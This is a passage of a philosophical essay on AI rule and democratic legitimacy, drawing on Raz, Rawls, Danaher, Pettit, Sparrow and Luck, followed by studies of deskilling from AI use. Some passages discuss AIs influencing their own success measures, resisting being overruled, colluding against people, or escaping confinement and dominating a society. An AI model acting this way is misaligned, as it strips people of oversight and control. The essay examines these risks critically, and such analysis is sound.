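A long good record matters to Raz because "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". But a record can be weaker evidence than it looks. An AI with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster each year has a better than even chance of getting through 30 years without one. Rost adds that an AI in government would change the society by which people judge it, so they would struggle to tell how things would have gone without it. A much more capable AI could also learn to influence the measures of its success. Evidence would be best where people could still make a comparison, for example if one town followed the AI and a similar town nearby did not.

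Placani thinks that even good evidence would only justify people in acting as if the AI were legitimate, and they still would not know that it is. People may also lack a common scale for weighing better results against deciding for themselves. Kirby finds that Raz's writings can be read either way on whether people must reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions for legitimacy before it has authority over them. If this belief is not required, a good enough AI would already have authority over people who had sensible reasons to distrust it. If it is required, an AI has no authority over people who cannot judge its quality, however good it is.

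Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying experts helps people only if they can identify the experts more easily than they can identify the right answers. In a society with many moral outlooks, people will tend to pick different experts, so no expert will have authority over everyone. The same could easily happen with AI if conservatives trusted one company's model and progressives trusted another's.

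Other critics think Raz's test measures the wrong thing. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the test gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. For example, someone who is bad with money might do well to treat a thrifty neighbour's advice as binding, but this wouldn't entitle the neighbour to demand obedience. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes cannot fully explain democratic authority. If these critics are right, a longer record of good results would not give an AI the right to govern.

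Kenneth Himma's *The Nature of Authority* holds that only "personal beings" can issue authoritative directives. If so, an AI that is not a person cannot command anyone, no matter how wise it is. A parliament could still give the AI's decisions the force of law, but the authority behind them would be the parliament's.

### Would a good explanation be enough?

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rulers must therefore be able to justify what they do with reasons that all such citizens could accept, which Rawls called "public reason". An AI that gave no reasons would fail this requirement even if all its decisions were right.

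Rost distinguishes opacity, where people cannot see an AI's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can see it but no human mind could follow it. Better research tools might remove opacity. Rost expects a far superior AI to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people understood. But an answer that is very hard to find can have a short justification. For example, mathematicians could check the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture even though nobody had found it in decades. Similarly, even if only a superior AI could find the best plan for managing a region's water, ten pages might be enough to justify it.

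An AI that explained itself this well would meet most of Rawls's objection, provided that it gave the real reasons for its decisions. But citizens could then judge its plans for themselves, so it is less obvious why the AI would need the power to impose them. Nobody has time to read thousands of plans, which is a good argument for delegation. People might also reject good reasons that went against their interests, as the slaveholders in Bentham's Bulldog's example would. That is an argument for handover, but anyone who makes it still has to show what gives the AI the right to rule. Under Jürgen Habermas's theory, even good explanations would not be enough, because laws must come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and people who only hear the reasons for a decision afterwards have not taken part in making it.

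*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) develops a related objection to systems that governments already use. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and so limit what the people within it can do, not a seizure of power by machines. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

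Danaher compares this to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each product wherever there is space. Books may end up next to garden hoses, so workers need the algorithm to tell them where to go. The system wastes less space and the workers know why it exists, but nobody could keep track of the stock without it. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more about public decisions than these workers know about the warehouse. If an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses. At present, trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting code often prevent this.

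An AI that explained itself well would restore understanding but give people no part in the decision, so about half of Danaher's objection would remain. Danaher acknowledges that algorithms can catch more tax evaders and might reduce officials' biases, so getting rid of them would also have moral drawbacks. Chomanski likewise weighs the threat to legitimacy against governments' good reasons for using algorithms.

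In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) doubts that opacity is the real problem with algocracy, or rule by algorithms. Secretive officials lose legitimacy because they violate duties they owe to the public, and algorithms do not seem to have such duties. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments. The argument is more persuasive about an AI that rules alone than about today's systems, which officials and companies choose to use. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that such systems already govern people. For instance, companies enforce laws with automated tools, and often over-enforce them to reduce their liability.

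Explanations can also create a new kind of dependence. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* makes this case against two common remedies, counterfactual explanations and transparency. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed the decision. For example, a family might learn that it would have received a housing benefit if its income had been £2,000 lower, but not whether the income limit is fair. Transparency is of little use to people who need an expert to interpret what is disclosed. If the AI is the only expert able to explain its decisions, people have to rely on it even when they want to challenge one.

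### Equality and the perfect politician

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Rost points out that people under a far more capable ruler might be unable to tell whether it treated them as equals, even if it did. A good explanation would help a lot. The water board's AI could publish the weight it gave each district's needs, and residents of the eastern district could then check that theirs counted as much as anyone else's, but they would still have no say in how to weigh those needs.

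Lechterman questions whether equality gives people any reason to reject AI rule. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would have much more freedom than a system that only collected and carried out citizens' preferences, because it would decide which preferences deserved any weight.

Many philosophers are instrumentalists, who justify democracy by its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that if developers can fix AI's biases and protect it from manipulation, a consistent instrumentalist must accept a moral obligation to hand decisions to an AI ruler. Social egalitarians such as Kolodny and Viehoff, who object to some people being socially inferior to others, might have no complaint either, because an AI ruler would not live among people or enjoy privileges.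 Leading theories of democracy therefore seem to imply that democracy could become obsolete. Lechterman doesn't welcome this conclusion, and thinks philosophers need a better case for democracy.

His argument against the egalitarians assumes that nobody holds power through the algocrat, but whoever trained it might have far more influence than everyone else. Danaher notes that if an elite designs the system, the threat of algocracy becomes the old threat of epistocracy. The argument also assumes that the algocrat is not a member of society. If AIs came to count as persons, an AI ruler might be everyone's superior in the way egalitarians object to. If they did not count as persons, Himma's theory implies that they could not command anyone. So it would be hard to design an algocrat that had authority without superior status.

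### What can still be said for democracy?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a defence based on results. Landemore argues that groups of people who think differently can outperform individual experts, because when they deliberate they notice different things and get stuck in different places. Landemore draws on the work of Scott Page, who showed how diversity also helps when people simply average their estimates:

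$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $x_i$ is person $i$'s estimate, $n$ is the number of people and $\bar{x}$ is their average estimate. The group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. Suppose a town will need 100 new homes, and three people estimate 82, 91 and 133. Their average is 102, which is closer to 100 than any of their estimates. The members' average squared error is 498 and the spread is 494, so the group's squared error is 4.

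An AI that estimated 101 would still beat them. The formula guarantees that a group does at least as well as its typical member, but the group can still lose to an outsider who is much better than all of them. Developers can also run many AI agents that try different approaches, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes, though agents with similar training may make similar mistakes. Rost notes that Landemore's argument assumes that people share a way of thinking, and leaves open what happens when one party thinks in a completely different way.

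People could still improve the AI's decisions if their mistakes differed from its own. If the AI estimated 104 homes and the people's average was 98, the midpoint of 101 could be closer to the true number than either. This is a good reason to keep consulting people, but an algocrat could consult everyone and still make the final decision. Landemore's argument is therefore a strong defence of democracy against rule by human experts, but probably a weaker one against rule by a superior AI.

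Instrumentalists could also count how governing affects the people who do it. If self-government makes people more capable and independent, as Mill thought, a ruler that left them passive would have worse results than its record on growth and health suggested. This defence of self-government is weaker if people could develop those qualities in other ways, such as by running clubs and businesses.

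The remaining defence doesn't depend on results, and is close to Lovett and Zuehl's idea of joint authorship. As Lechterman explains it, people would feel alienated from a society made by an AI even if the AI always served their interests. Lazar (2024) similarly argues in *Automatic Authorities* that a community determines its own affairs only if the right people exercise power in it. Republican philosophers add that a ruler with unchecked power would leave its subjects unfree even if it were benevolent. An AI that explained every decision perfectly would still face all of these objections.

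Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much alienation matters, and that many people might accept it in return for much less injustice. They might well be right to accept it if the alternative were famine. But they would have to accept alienation only if they could not get the same benefits by taking an AI's advice, or by letting it carry out particular tasks under their control. In a country that is already fairly well governed, the extra benefit of letting an AI rule might be quite small.

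## Would people governed by a benevolent AI be free?

Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic, think that even a benevolent ruler can leave people unfree, and their standard example is a slave.

### The kind master

Suppose a slave has a kind master who never gives an order and lets the slave choose where to live, what work to do and whom to marry. If freedom only means that nobody gets in one's way, this slave is free. The Romans thought the slave was still unfree, because the slave needs the master's permission to do these things. The philosopher Philip Pettit said in an interview with Persuasion that, for the Romans, being free required having no "boss".

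Pettit (2026) develops this into a theory in *Domination and Subordination*. An agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will. For example, an employer that could sack staff for talking about politics dominates them even if it lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit objects most to this power when it extends to "basic liberties" such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

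States and companies can dominate people, and presumably an AI could too if it pursued goals and recognised its own power. Mill objected to good despots because their subjects become passive, but Pettit's objection would hold even if the subjects stayed active.

Kolodny has accused republicans of worrying about mere possibilities, since almost anyone might do almost anything. Pettit replies that an agent dominates people if it can already interfere with them at will, but the chance that such an agent might appear is not domination. An AI that ran a country's courts and police, with nobody able to stop it, would dominate the citizens even if it was very unlikely to harm them. A securely confined AI that might one day escape would not yet dominate anyone, and people should worry about it in proportion to the chance of escape.

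Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter doubt that the power to interfere matters apart from the odds that it will be used. According to *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), they suggest that the ordinary idea of freedom as an absence of interference may explain the same harms equally well, since masters are dangerous mainly because they tend to interfere. Suppose a kind master has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interfering seriously in a slave's life each year, while a citizen of a rough city has a 1 in 100 chance of being robbed. If only the odds matter, the slave is in this respect freer than the citizen. Many people would find that absurd, which counts in Pettit's favour, although they may be reacting partly to the fact that real masters were rarely so reliable. If Kramer and Carter are right, an AI that was almost certain never to interfere would reduce people's freedom very little.

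### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people would survive at their sufferance, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owner was. The argument has four premises:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if anything dominates them.
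3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.

It follows that people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Here "arbitrarily" means that nothing forces the AI to respect people's interests as they themselves judge them, not that it acts unfairly or at random.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. Sparrow sees some merit in the idea of a friendlier AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it, but holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing them. People could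 not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it promised to step down whenever they asked, they would depend on it to keep that promise, like slaves whose master had promised to free any who asked.

Sparrow draws on writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for the claim that people could not limit a superintelligence, and calls it "an article of faith" in their field. The fourth premise depends on this claim. But if the claim is true, the argument applies to much more than AI government. A superintelligence that held no office would still dominate people if it could interfere in their lives at will, so rejecting handover is not enough to answer Sparrow.

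Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. His premises don't fully support this conclusion, because freedom is not the only thing people should want. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably give up some freedom for a cure. Sparrow grants that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but thinks the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed".

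### Luck's reply

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) argues that if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people have a reason not to build one, whatever the chances of making it friendly. The paper compares the decision to boarding a plane. People fly despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

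Luck then puts God in the place of the AI. The philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in people's choices, and people could neither overthrow God nor face God as an equal. Being good would not stop God from dominating people, just as being friendly would not stop the AI. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should also want God not to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, has to reject one of the premises.

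Luck rejects the first, that people should want to be completely free. In Luck's example, a decadent future humanity decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could never act against humanity's interests would let this happen, but an AI that was able to act against them would step in. The second AI dominates humanity, but the future under it is better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", as free as possible while something can still interfere for the right reasons. Luck compares this to parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and good care.

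This is a good objection to the view that freedom outweighs everything else, but Sparrow doesn't quite hold that view. It is less successful at showing that domination by a friendly AI "might not be so bad", in the words of Luck's subtitle. The example requires something that can stop humanity, but it could still be subject to control itself, just as a police force can prevent murders without being above the law. Luck could answer that if all of humanity agreed on an atrocity, the check would have to come from outside humanity. But the aliens have a stake in the decision too, so a republican could give them a share in controlling the AI. Parents are also an imperfect comparison, since courts can remove children from cruel parents and most children grow up. Luck acknowledges that adults are less vulnerable than children and does not argue that they need a parent.

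The comparison with God also makes an AI's interference look easier to justify than it is. Swinburne's God is good by definition, so any interference would be for the right reasons, but people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call Luck's approach "highly problematic" if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. If it were, people might be right to accept its rule, but they would still have lost some of their freedom.

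### Binding the AI

People might keep their freedom if they could build or bind an AI so that it lacked arbitrary power. Sparrow considers an AI that could never want to act against people's interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Sparrow also wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Luck has a good answer to this second doubt. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

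But an AI with fixed good intentions could still get people's interests wrong. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI designed to help people flourish, asks when such a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the right to define that good. If the AI's makers define it, people will live permanently under the makers' judgement. A better design would be an AI that could not resist when people overruled it, even if it thought they were wrong. This would meet Pettit's requirement much more directly, as long as no company could secretly change the design.

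It might also mean a less admirable AI. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that if Aristotle was roughly right about virtue, a highly intelligent agent can flourish only if it is willing to choose its own projects and resist arbitrary interference. An AI like that might be wise and kind, but people could not count on correcting it. An AI that accepted subordination would be safer for people but flourish less. Sparrow similarly sees a "profound tension" between an AI's freedom and human freedom.

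Institutions could also bind an AI. Pettit does not think that every government dominates its citizens, even though every government taxes them and makes laws they dislike. He names three powers that a government must lack, and the checks that citizens can use against each. An AI would need similar checks:

| Unchecked power | Check on a government | What people would need under an AI |
|---|---|---|
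| To keep people in the country | A constitutional right to leave | Somewhere to go that the AI does not govern |
| To treat similar people differently | General laws and independent courts | Courts that can detect unfair treatment without the AI's help |
| To choose laws regardless of citizens' views | Elections, protests and legal challenges | A practical way to change the AI's policies or replace it |

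Pettit's test is whether people who lose out have good reason to think their loss was "tough luck" rather than a sign of ill will. When the hypothetical town's AI cut the water pressure in the eastern district, residents would have needed reason to believe that a properly working system with no bias against them would have made the same decision. This might be easier to check with an AI than with human officials, because engineers could give a copy of the system the same data with the districts' names swapped and see whether the cut moved.

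Citizens would find it much harder to keep the power to replace the AI. Rost points out that republicans usually respond to domination by narrowing an institution's mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing officials. None of these would be enough if the AI dominated people simply by being much more capable, because people might be unable to use an override that existed on paper. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different aims could check one another. That would help, but under Pettit's theory it could still fail. He describes a café full of hostile racists, who together dominate a customer if each knows that the rest would back them up. Several AIs that knew they would support one another against people could likewise act as a single master. Even if the AIs were real rivals, people might be safe only while the rivalry lasted.

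Even if an AI ruler needed people's cooperation, they might not be able to withdraw it. Subjects keep a despot in power by paying taxes and obeying orders, but they can't simply stop together if they have no shared plan and no reason to expect that others will stop too. Pettit therefore thinks Étienne de La Boétie's sixteenth-century argument that subjects can always withdraw their cooperation from a despot is a fallacy. A constitution could provide a shared plan, for example by ending an AI's mandate automatically unless voters renewed it. Whether that would work against a far more capable AI is mostly a question about engineering and institutions, which can't be answered using Pettit's theory.

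### Fewer masters

An AI ruler might also free people from one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman republicans distinguished domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private parties (*dominium*). Most people have probably had more trouble with private domination, by husbands, employers, landlords and local bullies. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora. Pettit argues that Nora would not be free until the law took this power away, even if Torvald regretted having it. An incorruptible AI that enforced good laws everywhere could take such power away from everyone in Torvald's position. In a 1997 passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wrote that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of republic he described.

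Pettit also accepts that freedom from domination comes in degrees, so we can ask whether a benevolent AI would reduce the total amount of domination. Suppose a society has 1,000 people with 10 basic liberties each, and 400 of them have a private master who can interfere at will in 3 of those liberties, which puts 1,200 liberties under someone's unchecked power. An AI that ended all of this but could itself interfere in everything would have power over all 10,000, so domination would rise about eightfold. Actual interference might still fall a great deal. If the private masters interfered with 1 in 20 of the liberties they controlled each year, and the AI with 1 in 10,000, violations would fall from 60 a year to 1.

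Whether such an AI would make people freer therefore depends on whether Pettit is right that unchecked power reduces freedom even when it isn't used. If he is right, the case for rule by the AI is strongest where people already have many masters. In a civil war in which 20 armed gangs could each do anything to anyone, replacing them with one AI would leave people with one master instead of 20. The case is weakest in a country with decent laws and courts, where many people already have some protection from one another. There, an AI that helped tenants and employees enforce their rights, but remained under the control of courts and voters, could reduce domination by landlords and employers without becoming a new master.

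### Losing the main part

Superior minds could also leave people with little of importance to decide. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, makes this criticism of the Culture, the society in a series of science-fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. The Culture's people are rich, healthy and mostly happy, and they live for about 400 years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their major ships and population centres. Yudkowsky thinks the main problem is that the Minds have taken over "the role of main character", and that banning them from using people as pawns, as they sometimes do, would not address it.

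Yudkowsky sees the same problem in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children fight the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have led the armies without them. Likewise, the Culture's people justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilisations, although the Minds could do this faster and better. The people can also play extremely complicated games, but nothing important depends on who wins.

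This loss is different from domination. An AI with unchecked power would dominate people even if it never used that power, though it might leave every decision to them. An adviser with no power could still displace people if its advice were so good that they saw no point in arguing. Courts and elections can limit domination, but they don't give people anything important to do. To address displacement, Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences out of human affairs, letting people gradually grow into Minds themselves, or creating new people who would not feel overshadowed. Changing how people feel would not reduce domination, because a master has just as much power over a contented slave.

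*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people so tired of making decisions that they become "happy slaves" of an AI that decides what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. They would lose the main part of their freedom as soon as they stopped choosing, but the AI would dominate them only if it could interfere with their choices at will, for instance by refusing to let them take the decisions back.

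Yudkowsky asks whether people would want the Minds around if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. Many would probably say no, but that option may not exist. One reader of his essay replied that people need something like the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky accepts that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible, so his essay is a poor argument for refusing a cure that only a superintelligence could find.

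Even without AI, most people have never had a major role in public life. People can also enjoy an activity that machines do far better, as many chess players do. One voter rarely changes the result of an election, but a town that argues about its water supply and then votes does decide the matter. If everyone votes for whatever the AI recommends because it is always right, their arguments no longer affect the result, although their votes still do. This is most likely on technical questions, such as which pipes will burst next. It is less likely when residents are choosing between a park and a swimming pool, because the answer depends largely on what they want, which they may not know until they have argued about it.

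## Do people lose the ability to decide when machines decide better?

A town that votes for whatever its AI recommends gets no practice in working out what to do. Long before AI, political writers worried that people governed well by others would lose the ability to govern themselves.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill objected that even a good despot with "superhuman mental activity" would be managing "a mentally passive people". He was answering the view that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He granted that such a despot would make good laws, appoint the best officials and know what was going on in every district. But he argued that hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when their answer will have no effect. People would stay capable in their own households and trades, and a few scholars and officials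 would know a good deal, but most people would understand public affairs about as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry.

Mill also imagined a despot who allowed a free press and elected councils but kept the final say. He thought this would preserve much of the public's ability but couldn't last. Sooner or later most people would disagree with the despot, who would have to either silence them or give way and so stop being a despot. An AI that encouraged debate but kept the last word would face the same choice.

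Two decades earlier, Alexis de Tocqueville had described a milder danger in *Democracy in America*, an elected government that looks after its citizens' safety and pleasures, manages their main concerns, and spares them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". Tocqueville thought that losing freedom in small matters was especially dangerous because they come up every day. He expected people who never manage their own minor affairs to lose the habit of deciding, and then to choose their rulers badly even though they still have the vote.

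Mill describes people who lose the ability to decide because they have lost the authority to do so. The hypothetical water board is closer to Tocqueville's case, in which people lose that ability even though they keep their authority. Some AI safety researchers now call this "enfeeblement", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes as people becoming dependent on AI for mental work they used to do themselves.

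Neither writer had much evidence. Mill relied on Greece, Rome and some generalisations about "Oriental" peoples that are worthless as history. Researchers have now measured how using AI affects people's skills, but the skills they measured are much narrower than governing.

### Doctors who worked with AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics started using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it only on some days, so researchers could see how the doctors did without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the resulting study by Budzyń and colleagues. In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6 percentage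 points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed. The later group included more men, but that should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season could have affected the result. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skill.

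Patients might have gained overall even if the doctors did get worse. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about a fifth. With that increase, the Polish doctors would have found adenomas in about 34% of patients when using the AI. If their rate without it fell to 22.4%, they would still find adenomas in more patients than before as long as the AI was available for over half of the examinations. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or someone has to check its work.

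Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill among doctors in Norway after they stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change between the first and last stages in either group.

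However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the true effect could be almost as bad as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by the last stage, which could have hidden a decline.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the skill comes back once people stop using the AI. But a government that relied on AI every day would, like the Polish doctors, have no break from it in which to recover the skill.

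*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies and, according to a 2026 author commentary, 53 doctors. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better when working without AI, while the weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but warns that the research team included developers of the AI.

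### Getting the answer first

The doctors in these studies already had the skill. People who are still learning may never acquire it, and over a generation that could do more damage than a few experts getting worse at it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without help. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used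 books, scoring about 27 out of 100 instead of 32. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had used books, so the hints largely prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results.

The pupils' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the chatbot answered correctly only about half the time. The researchers still think the main problem was copying, not the chatbot's mistakes. The pupils did not notice that they had learned less. GPT-4 was not a superior AI at this task. A more reliable chatbot would have misled fewer pupils but given them even less reason to do the work. The trial can't show how long the harm lasts, because each exam came straight after the practice.

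Adults can show the same effect within 15 minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI that had the solutions. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

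In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people before giving them access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed a similar pattern. The effect is probably real but smaller than the first experiment suggested. People also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and might try harder when something depends on their answers.

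How people used the AI seems to matter a good deal. After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked them:

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Later problems solved without AI | Later problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

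The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Bastani and colleagues' trial is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided which pupils got hints.

A smaller trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), found the same divide among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. But people who used the assistant to understand the code did much better than people who let it write everything.

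### Why Go players improved

Professional Go players have lived with superior AI longer than almost anyone, and their play has improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chances of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more novel moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves had been.

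The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a Go program, though such a sudden change after decades of stagnation is hard to explain otherwise. It also uses a program as the judge, which rewards players for copying programs, so some of the gain may be memorised openings. But players can still use memorised openings without the machine, whereas the Turkish pupils could not do the same with their answers.

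The rules of Go forbid help during a match, so players have a strong reason to learn from the program instead of just getting moves from it. They also choose their own move first and can then compare it with the program's. The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot could get the answer before trying the problem, and some may not have expected the exam to be so hard without it. Even professionals can let AI do the work for them. After a later trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, Alp Sungu, who also worked on the pupils' trial, said that teachers seemed to be using AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework, "with very minimal interaction".

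People probably keep or improve a skill when they decide first, then compare their decision with the AI's, and know they will have to decide alone again. The hypothetical town's engineers worked this way in the first year. However, there is better evidence that this can prevent skill loss than that it will improve skill. Outside Go, pupils who used the hint-giving tutor did only as well as they would have with books.

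Public decisions also give much poorer feedback than Go, where a program can show a player within seconds that a move cut their chance of winning by 10%.

### Borrowed judgements

Deciding also requires people to form their own views about what matters. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were giving this up. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that did not reflect the user's values. It rated the potential as severe for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for replaced value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions in about 1 in 6,000. For example, some users asked Claude to write messages to their partners and sent them word for word.

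These rates are low, but 1 in 1,300 is still about 770 in every million conversations. People also tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its AI to please users might get more of them. But the study measured the potential for harm, not whether anyone's judgement got worse. It had no earlier measurements of the same people, who might otherwise have let a friend or some other source decide for them. The problem was most common in personal matters such as relationships, so the study provides little evidence about how people form political opinions.

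### From a person to a public

Many writers draw conclusions about the fate of democracy directly from findings like these. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* (2026) argues that people who let AI think for them will lose the skills they need to question power, and that opaque government algorithms will make those skills harder to use. Minow's *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges* (2026) compares AI to autocratic leaders, arguing that both make people passive and weaken their capacity to reason and act. These are largely Mill's and Tocqueville's arguments with some new evidence, but the evidence is about individuals. The Stimson Center itself mentions an earlier, unfounded fear that calculators would ruin people's mathematics.

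Losing a little skill may not matter much to a large group. Suppose 1,000 residents vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each has a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others. About 650 will vote correctly. If relying on AI reduced each resident's chance to 60%, about 600 would still vote correctly, and the majority would almost never be wrong.

Now suppose nobody loses any skill, but a quarter of the residents vote the way one popular AI suggests. When the AI is wrong, only about 490 of the 1,000 will vote the right way, so the town will usually be wrong too. In this example, sharing a source does far more harm than losing skill, and tests of individuals working alone can't detect that harm. But the example assumes that most residents would be right on their own. On a difficult technical question, most of them might be wrong without the AI, and following a good one would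 help.

The studies also tested people on tasks with correct answers. A citizen who is worse at fractions after 15 minutes with a chatbot may be just as good as before at noticing that a minister is lying, or at bargaining with neighbours over a new road. No trial has measured whether years of using AI make people worse at either.

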